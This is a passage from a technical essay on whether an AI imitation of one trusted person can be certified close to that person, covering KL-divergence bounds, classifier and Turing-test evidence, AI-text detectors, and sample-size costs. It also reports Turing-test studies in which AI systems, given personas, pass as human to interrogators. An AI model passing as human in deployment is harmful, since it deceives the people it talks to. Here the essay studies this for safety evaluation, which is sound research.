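Ordinary accuracy is misleading when the test set is unbalanced. If 99% of the test replies came from the person, a classifier that labeled every reply "person" would have 99% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

Suppose a classifier is right about 55% of 10,000 test replies, half from the person and half from the network. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 56%. The lower end implies a total variation distance of at least 0.08. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in either direction is then at least 2 × 0.08², or about 0.013 nats per reply, which exceeds a limit of 0.01 nats. The person would have to write for about 830 hours to supply their half of the test replies, plus more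 for training.

A classifier's two error rates can give a higher lower bound on the KL divergence than its accuracy alone. A classifier that labels 10% of the network's replies and none of the person's as the network's has an accuracy of 55% on equal numbers of each. If it mislabels none of 5,000 human replies, its true error rate on human replies is probably below 3 in 5,000. The forward KL is then at least about 0.1 nats and the reverse KL at least about 0.4 nats.

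Accuracy is less useful for measuring a large divergence. Even if the classifier got all 10,000 replies right, its true error rates could be around 3 in 5,000, so the result would prove only that the forward KL is at least about 7 nats. The comparison with a better network on August 2026 web pages gave a lower bound of 138 nats for one network.

### Why a failed classifier gives no upper bound

An accuracy near 50% might mean that the sources are nearly the same, or that the classifier is bad. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) compared many judges on the same 557 pairs of chat transcripts in *Inverse Turing Bench*. One transcript in each pair was a chat between two people, the other was a chat between a person and an AI system, and the judge had to pick the one between two people. A classifier trained on word frequencies was right 47% of the time, so someone who had tried only that classifier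 would have found no difference between the two kinds of chat. But DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the same task, was right 78% of the time, and the commercial detector GPTZero was right 89% of the time.

*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) notes that the test's true value is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, which a trained classifier may not achieve. When a trained classifier fails to tell two populations apart, its accuracy doesn't show how far it is below that maximum. For example, the population that picks its replies from a hidden list of 10^20 has a total variation distance of almost 1 from the network, but no classifier trained on a practical number of replies could recognise it.

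This test is also very poor at detecting rare differences. If the network copies the person perfectly except for one disaster in 10,000 replies, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.005% of the time. Distinguishing that from chance would take about 600 million test replies, whereas generating 30,000 replies and checking them for disasters would probably find one.

A failed search would be better evidence for a theorem that requires only that no judge of limited power can tell the sources apart.

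### The best possible classifier

The error rate of the best possible classifier is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, so if we knew that error rate, we would know TV exactly. We still wouldn't know the KL divergence, which can be infinite even when TV is tiny.

The best classifier attributes each reply x to whichever source gives it the higher probability, so it needs only p(x), the reply's probability under the human demonstrators, and q(x), its probability under the imitator. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) approximates this classifier by taking q(x) from the network and replacing p(x) with the average of 20 people's ratings of how typical each sentence is. On short sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred.

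The HUSE score is computed from 100 human sentences and 100 generated ones. Each sentence becomes a point with two coordinates: its average rating from human judges, and its log-probability under the network divided by its length. A classifier uses the 16 nearest other points to predict whether each sentence is human or generated. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance and 0 means that it makes no errors.

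The table compares HUSE with a version that uses only the ratings. The last column is 1 − HUSE, which estimates a lower bound on total variation distance.

| Task | Ratings only | HUSE | Estimated minimum TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Headlines, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Chat replies, temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
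| Chat replies, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Story endings, temperature 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look much more human to the raters, but it moved the network's overall output further from what journalists write. The network had stopped producing the less predictable headlines that journalists write, and raters who see only one headline at a time can't notice what is missing.

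The networks are from 2019 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. With only 200 sentences, the margin of error on a TV of 0.14 is also about 0.14. The ratings are another weakness. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that HUSE is close to the ideal score if the ratings capture nearly everything relevant about p(x). If they miss even 0.1 bits of that information, HUSE could rise by up to 0.13, and checking whether they do requires the true probabilities. For a 500-token reply, raters would have to distinguish probabilities such as 10^−550 and 10^−560, which seems hopeless. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that a score of this kind can show that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good".

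### People as judges

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the classifier is a person who can ask questions. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages. Some systems received only basic instructions, and others were also told to act as a young, introverted person who uses slang. In a later experiment, each of the 396 games lasted 15 minutes.

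The table shows how often the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

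Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators aren't significantly better than chance at identifying the person. They point out that random guessing would produce the same result, so they included ELIZA to check that interrogators could detect a bad imitation. But small samples make it easier to pass. Among the online workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of 76 games, which wasn't significantly below 50%.

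Later tests are smaller. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games in Finnish in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than in English. Judges identified the person 47% of the time, were wrong 44% of the time and were undecided the rest of the time. Their measure, the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.03, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Judges did worst when they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a human.

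*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that is the closest match to an imitator of one trusted person. The system imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages, and 20 friends and colleagues acted as judges. They chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and the system over a friend pretending to be that person in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the true rate behind the 13 out of 20 could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The paper also describes a separate test in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. Current methods failed with these judges but did far better with strangers.

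### Why passing differs from matching

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is itself evidence that it differs from people. Anyone who reversed the interrogators' verdicts would identify the AI system 73% of the time. Because these judges compare one conversation of each kind, the formula for single replies doesn't apply. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give a bound on the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one:

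chance ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If we treat the two conversations as independent, a rate of 73% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.26, or at least 0.19 if we use the lower end of the 95% interval. If we count a whole conversation as one reply, a network within 0.01 nats of people would win between 43% and 57% of its games against them, whoever the judge was.

Jones and Bergen's explanation for the result is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AI systems behave, and a system can fit that idea better than a real person does. They argue that such a system needn't be counted as failing the test, because some people would also seem more human than others. That is reasonable for a test of humanlikeness, but an imitation guarantee requires the network to seem unconvincing as often as people do.

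Even a 50% win rate wouldn't show that the distributions match. An interrogator sees only one conversation with each witness, so a network that always used the same convincing answers could do as well as a perfect imitator. The persona creates this kind of problem, because the online workers were 39 years old on average, and a network that always acts like a young introvert is far from that group, however believable each conversation is. Some games are also designed to hide differences. Segersven and Henttonen told their model to match the length of the human's answer so that judges couldn't use length as a clue.

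### What detectors find in the same conversations

Hager and colleagues took their 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, so we can compare the interrogators with automated judges. The interrogators identified the human in 55% of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%. When the AI system had a persona, the accuracy of both models fell from over 90% to under 60%, and that of the interrogators fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in text, was about as accurate with personas as without, but it recognised ELIZA only 59% of the time, while the two language models always did.

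GPTZero also classified the transcripts one at a time, getting about 77% of them right. The distance between the people and this mix of AI systems is therefore at least 0.55, which implies a KL of at least 0.6 nats per conversation, 60 times epsilon. The detectors are newer than the AI systems in the transcripts and may have been trained on those systems' output. The bound would still hold unless a detector had been trained on these particular transcripts, which are public.

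People are sometimes better judges than machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people correctly told humans from machines in spoken conversations 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45%. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked the real group discussion over a simulated one 61% of the time.

A detector's accuracy also depends on whose writing it is tested on. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Another team built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions exam and reported near-perfect results, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. To test an imitator of one person, an evaluator should therefore train the classifier on that person's replies.

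Proving that two sources differ is also easier than identifying the source of one text. In Schnell's example, a detector correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of AI essays, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.90. But if only 1% of essays come from AI, about 84% of the essays the detector flags as AI were written by humans.

### How detection improves with more replies

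More text from the same source can't make the best possible classifier worse, as Schnell notes, but real judges often don't benefit from it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did no better in games with more messages. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and accuracy, and *The Collective Turing Test* found no significant effect of length.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge's best possible accuracy approaches 100% exponentially fast with the number of independent replies seen from one source. The number of replies needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/TV².

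Suppose a feature such as a greeting appears in 53.5% of the network's replies and 46.5% of the person's, and the two are otherwise identical. The forward KL is 0.0098 nats per reply, just within the limit. The table shows how often a judge who knows about the feature would be right if they guessed based on whether most of the replies had it.

| Replies from one source | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
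| 1 | 53.5% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% |

A colleague who reads the network's letters for a year could therefore recognise it with near certainty, even though it meets epsilon on every reply. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that Chakraborty and colleagues assume both distributions are known. A real judge first has to discover the feature, and needs human replies as well as the network's to do so.

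### Training a critic to estimate KL

Accuracy leads to KL only through total variation distance, which limits the result. Another method bounds the KL directly. It trains a *critic*, a function f that gives every reply a score, ideally high for the person's replies and low for the network's. For any bounded critic, the *Donsker–Varadhan* bound is

forward KL ≥ (average of f over the person's replies) − ln (average of e^f over the network's replies)

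The best critic is ln [p(x)/q(x)], which makes the two sides equal. A classifier trained on equal numbers of replies from each source estimates the same quantity, because the log-odds that a reply is human equal this log-ratio. The critic is therefore a classifier scored on its confidence as well as on which source it picks.

In the earlier example, the person answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the imitator with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A crude critic f gives "maybe" a score of 1 and the other answers 0. The average score over the person's answers is 0.25. The average of e^f over the imitator's answers is 0.9 + 0.1e, or 1.172, and its logarithm is 0.159. The bound is the difference between 0.25 and 0.159, which is 0.091 nats, not far below the true value of 0.117.

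As with a classifier, a low result may just mean that the critic is bad. Estimating the bound from samples creates another problem, because very rare replies can dominate the average of e^f. Suppose a critic gives a score of 20 to replies that the network writes one time in a billion, and zero to all others. Those rare replies raise the average from 1 to about 1.49, but a sample of a million replies will almost certainly contain none of them. The estimated bound is then about 0.4 nats too high, or 40 times epsilon.

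McAllester and Stratos show that, once we allow for such unseen replies, an estimate from N samples can't guarantee more than ln N nats. They also found an error in the theory behind MINE, a well-known method that uses a neural network as the critic. The paper that introduced MINE claimed that a moderate number of samples is always enough, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

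An evaluator who can read the network's probabilities can avoid this problem. Let r be any other network, and use ln [r(x)/q(x)] as the critic. The average of e^f over the replies of the network under test is then the sum of q(x) × r(x)/q(x), which is exactly 1, so its logarithm is zero and doesn't have to be estimated. This leaves the average of ln r(x) − ln q(x) over the person's replies, which is the loss of the network under test minus the loss of r. This is the earlier comparison with a better network, which can therefore prove a large gap from few replies.

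## Assumptions under which a small divergence can be shown

No realistic sample of long replies is enough to prove that an imitator is close to a person, although an evaluator can use a better network to prove that it is far. To show closeness, the evaluator has to assume something about the person, accept a weaker kind of closeness, or make the task small enough to estimate the divergence by counting replies.

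### If the person is one of the candidates

A network's architecture defines a huge list of candidate imitators, one for each setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Realizability then means that one of these settings reproduces the person exactly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this assumption to bound the error of *behavior cloning*, the ordinary kind of imitation learning that trains a network to predict recorded actions. They measure the error by the squared *Hellinger distance*:

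D_H²(p, q) = Σ [√p(x) − √q(x)]²

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. If a person answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the imitator does so with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.053 and the forward KL is 0.117 nats. The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL and can be far smaller. If the imitator never gives a reply that the person gives once in 1,000 times, but otherwise matches the person, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.001, while the forward KL is infinite.

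Suppose that training picks the candidate that gives the n recorded human replies the highest probability. If the person is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D_H² ≤ 2 ln(number of candidates / δ) / n

The formula holds because the chance that a wrong candidate fits the human replies as well as the correct one falls quickly as the number of replies grows. For one reply, the average of √(q/p) is 1 − D_H²/2. Over n independent replies, the average of the product of these ratios is at most exp(−n D_H²/2), and this bound also applies to the chance of a wrong candidate fitting as well. Adding up these chances over all the candidates gives the formula, which doesn't depend on the length of the replies.

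A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Getting D_H² down to 0.01 therefore takes about 2.2 trillion replies, which is about 280 from every person alive. Raising the confidence by reducing δ from one in 20 to one in a million adds only about 2,200 replies.

Even that result would be weaker than the forward KL limit of 0.01 nats, because the network could still leave out replies that the person sometimes gives. The network could also cause a disaster in about 1% of replies, even if the person never causes one.

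### Why loss can't confirm realizability

Realizability rules out the hidden list of 10^20 replies, since a billion weights can't store it, but it still allows a person whose replies come from a short pseudorandom program. If that program were among the candidates, it would fit the replies best, so the formula would still hold, but ordinary training would probably never find it. The evaluator therefore also has to assume that training finds the best candidate.

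Held-out loss can't check whether the person is among the candidates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out what a comparison with the best candidate measures:

loss − lowest loss of any candidate = forward KL − lowest forward KL of any candidate

Both sides are zero whenever training finds the best candidate, even if that candidate is 50 nats from the person.

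Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walker, an Atari game, a car-racing game and a bracket-closing task. Each demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as its imitator, so realizability held by design. The results support the theory but aren't evidence that a network can represent a person.

*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) uses approximation theory to argue that transformers, the design behind most language models, can control the error from an imperfect list of candidates. Such an argument shows that a large enough network has a suitable parameter setting, but not that a particular network is large enough or that its training found that setting.

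Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, doubt that realizability holds in practice, because a network of limited capacity may be unable to represent something as complex as all the text on the internet. They also show that a small failure of the assumption can lead to a large divergence. Even if some candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.001 from the person, next-token training on 500-token replies can pick one whose squared distance is around 0.5, up to a constant factor. This can happen because training minimises KL, and the candidate closest in KL may not be the closest in Hellinger distance.

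### Guarantees for KL itself

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, bound the forward KL directly, and don't assume that the person is among the candidates. Apart from constant factors, their bound is

forward KL ≤ lowest forward KL of any candidate + (HG + 1) ln(number of candidates / δ) / n

Here H is the number of tokens in a reply, and every candidate must give each token at least e^−G times the probability the person gives it. They argue that the growth Rohatgi and colleagues found comes from measuring error by Hellinger distance, because their own bound does not multiply the lowest KL by H.

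The second term depends on the reply length, and Xu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If replies are 500 tokens long and every candidate gives every token a probability of at least one in five million, G is about 15.4 and HG + 1 is about 7,700. With a billion weights, reducing the second term to 0.01 nats would then take roughly 10^16 replies, before constant factors. More data can't reduce the first term, so if the best candidate is 20 nats from the person, the bound never falls below 20 nats.

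A much smaller list of candidates makes the required sample small enough to collect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study people who act as if they were maximising a score, with some randomness. For text, the probability of a reply is proportional to e^score, where the score is a weighted sum of d known features, such as length or politeness. If the person fits this description exactly, the average forward KL approaches d/(2n) as the number of replies, n, grows. With 100 features, it would take only about 5,000 replies, or 830 hours of writing, to reach 0.01 nats. But under this model, two replies with the same features are equally likely, even if one of them is gibberish. If the person doesn't fit the description, the forward KL includes an extra term of unknown size, which is the distance from the person to the model with the best set of weights.

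If the person fits this model exactly, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee also covers reverse KL, up to a constant factor. Xu and colleagues' bound covers only forward KL. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves guarantees for reverse KL even when the demonstrator isn't among the candidates, but they require the demonstrator's probability for each recorded action or for every possible action, which another network can provide but a person can't. They also require every candidate to have a finite reverse KL from the demonstrator. This assumes that no candidate does anything the demonstrator would never do, which is part of what a safety evaluator needs to establish.

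### Closeness to a limited judge

An evaluator could instead require only that no judge of limited power can tell the imitator from the person. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for yes-or-no predictions. The judge, called a *distinguisher*, is a program that takes a case and its outcome and outputs 0 or 1. A predictor passes if how often each distinguisher outputs 1 changes by at most ε when the real outcomes are replaced with ones drawn from the predictor's probabilities.

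The network that approves each payment request with probability 50% passes if none of the distinguishers considered can predict the rule-following clerk's decisions better than chance, but it fails if the clerk approves only legitimate requests and one of the distinguishers can detect fraud.

Dwork and colleagues prove that a passing predictor always exists, however complicated the person is. For distinguishers of size s that see the case, the outcome and the predicted probability, the predictor's size need only be about s/ε², so realizability need not be assumed. If the distinguishers can also question the predictor about other cases or read its code, as a safety auditor might want to, its size in their construction grows exponentially with 1/ε², which is 10,000 when ε is 0.01. They also show that, under plausible assumptions about computation, no construction can keep the size polynomial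 in s and 1/ε in this setting.

### What next-token training can guarantee

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the idea to text. Each distinguisher receives the beginning of a human text and the next k tokens, which either the person or the network wrote. A distinguisher's *advantage* is how much more often it flags the network's continuations than the person's, averaged over human texts and over every position in them. The paper's theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. It states that minimising next-token loss is enough to produce a network against which no distinguisher of a given size and running time has an advantage above ε.

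The proof turns any successful distinguisher into a way of improving the network:

1. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage α. Divide the text into blocks of k tokens, multiply the probability of every block that the distinguisher flags by e^−α, and rescale. This lowers the loss by at least α²/4k nats per token.
2. The improved network is only slightly larger than the old one, since it needs just the distinguisher and some extra memory.
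3. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher of the given size can have an advantage above ε.
4. Loss can't fall below zero, so larger improvements can occur at only a limited number of sizes. Choosing a size at random from ten times that number avoids them with 90% probability.

Nobody has to find the distinguisher, because training would already have made any improvement that could be derived from it. This holds only if training finds the lowest possible loss at each model size. But developers use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and may stop short of the minimum.

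For whole 500-token replies and an ε of 0.01, the threshold ε²/4k is 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token. If training stopped 0.001 nats per token above the minimum, the upper bound on the advantage would be √(4 × 500 × 0.001), or about 1.4, which is uninformative because an advantage can never exceed 1. Checking that the loss is close enough to the minimum would require a lower bound on the loss of every network of the same size.

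The network also has to be enormous. Its size in the theorem is proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the distinguisher. Against distinguishers with 1,000 nodes, the network would have about 4 × 10^16 nodes, ignoring constant factors, and the bound on its running time has hundreds of millions of digits.

Cao and Vempala think exponential running time is unavoidable for some kinds of text. For example, a text might give a large number followed by its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but no known efficient method can find them from the number. They also leave open how much human text is needed, since the theorem concerns the exact average loss rather than an estimate from a sample.

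### Would this exclude a rare disaster?

If a distinguisher in the class can recognise a disaster, the limit on its advantage also limits how often the network causes one. But averaging over positions makes this limit weak. For example, a network might always cause a disaster when it writes a reply from the beginning, but continue normally if a person has written the first token. In 500-token texts, the problem appears at only one starting position in 500, so the advantage is 0.002, well below an ε of 0.01.

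To guarantee that fewer than one complete reply in a million is a disaster, ε would have to be about 0.000000002. By the theorem's formula, the network would then need around 10^43 nodes. The guarantee would still not cover any disaster that only a larger program could recognise, such as a subtle flaw in computer code.

An evaluator can get a more practical result by fixing a list of checks in advance. Suppose 1,000 programs each look for one feature in a reply, such as a threat or a refund. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 53,000 human replies are enough to estimate how often each feature appears in human replies to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence across all 1,000 estimates together. The evaluator can measure the network's rates as precisely as needed by generating more replies. This method requires no assumption about how complicated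 the person is.

The number of human replies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, so about 28 million replies would be enough to cover every program of 8,000 bits. However, no computer could run all 2^8000 programs, and training a classifier searches only a small part of them.

Accepting this kind of closeness means believing that differences don't matter if no program in the chosen class can detect them. Dwork and colleagues argue that, for someone with limited computing power, a predictor that passes every efficient test is the best feasible model of the world. Passing such tests is a reasonable standard for many purposes, but it doesn't meet the conditions of a theorem about KL. Cao and Vempala show that a small KL implies a small advantage. The converse is false, because the population with the hidden list would pass any practical set of checks.

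### Ten standard replies and 100 kinds of letter

The remaining option is to narrow the task. Suppose a form sorts each incoming letter into one of 100 kinds, and the person answers by choosing one of ten standard replies. The imitator receives only the kind of letter, so it needs 100 lists of ten probabilities. A table of this size can represent any person's reply probabilities for each kind of letter, so realizability holds automatically.

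The imitator can use the person's past choices directly. If the person chose a reply c times in n letters of one kind, the *add-one* rule, which goes back to Laplace, gives that reply a probability of (c + 1)/(n + 10). Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, gives the guarantee for this rule. Whatever the person's true probabilities are, the forward KL is on average at most

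ln[1 + 9/(n + 1)]

Bringing this down to 0.01 nats takes 895 choices for each kind of letter, or 89,500 in total. At ten seconds each, that is about 250 hours of work. A better rule wouldn't help much, because *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound of the same order for every method.

This guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions of the study. A certificate needs more data because it has to hold, with stated confidence, for the one study that took place.

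| Guarantee of at most 0.01 nats per choice | Choices per kind of letter | Total choices | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average over repeated studies | 895 | 89,500 | 250 |
| 95% confidence for each kind, using a large-sample approximation | 1,600 | 160,000 | 440 |
| 95% confidence for the average over kinds, without the approximation | 18,000 | 1.8 million | 5,000 |
| 95% confidence for all kinds, for a network that already exists | 25,000 | 2.5 million | 6,900 |

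The 18,000 figure relies on the KL never being negative. If the KL averages 0.0005 nats over repeated studies, it can therefore exceed 0.01 nats in at most 5% of them.

The last row uses a bound that Mourtada quotes on the KL from the observed shares to the person's true probabilities. With 25,000 choices per kind, the evaluator can rule out every human distribution for which this KL exceeds 0.0044 nats. They then calculate the largest forward KL from any remaining distribution to the network. If the network matches the observed shares and gives each reply a probability of about 10%, the result is about 0.005 nats, and the network passes.

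A small divergence is harder to show when some replies are rare. A reply that never appears in 25,000 choices could still have a probability of about 0.4% under this bound. If the network gives it a probability of one in 10,000, that uncertainty alone raises the upper limit on the divergence to about 0.012 nats, so the network fails.

At the price Peterson and colleagues paid for ten-way judgements of photographs, 2.5 million choices would cost about $19,000, which is affordable. But they collected their judgements from a crowd, and 6,900 hours of work would take one trusted person about three and a half years full-time.

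Even the certified imitator can still be unsafe. After 895 choices, the add-one rule assigns a probability of 1 in 905 to a reply the person never chose, so the imitator would send that reply about 11 times in 10,000 letters. The protection comes from the short list, because someone can read all ten replies in advance and remove any that could cause a disaster.

The certificate still assumes that the person's choices are independent, that their habits stay the same during the study, and that they choose as they would at work. It also compares the imitator only with how often the person makes each choice given what the form records. If the person refunds honest customers and refuses dishonest ones who send the same kind of letter, an imitator that is perfect by this measure refunds both groups at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues accept that frequencies give probabilities a natural meaning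 when there are only a few types of case, but point out that this fails when every case has its own details.

The amount of data needed rises quickly when the job involves a sequence of choices. Suppose the person makes three ten-way choices per letter, and each can depend on the ones before it. The first choice then has 100 possible contexts, the second 1,000 and the third 10,000. Keeping the average forward KL for the whole sequence below 0.01 nats takes about 30 million choices, or 83,000 hours. Each further choice multiplies the total by more than ten.
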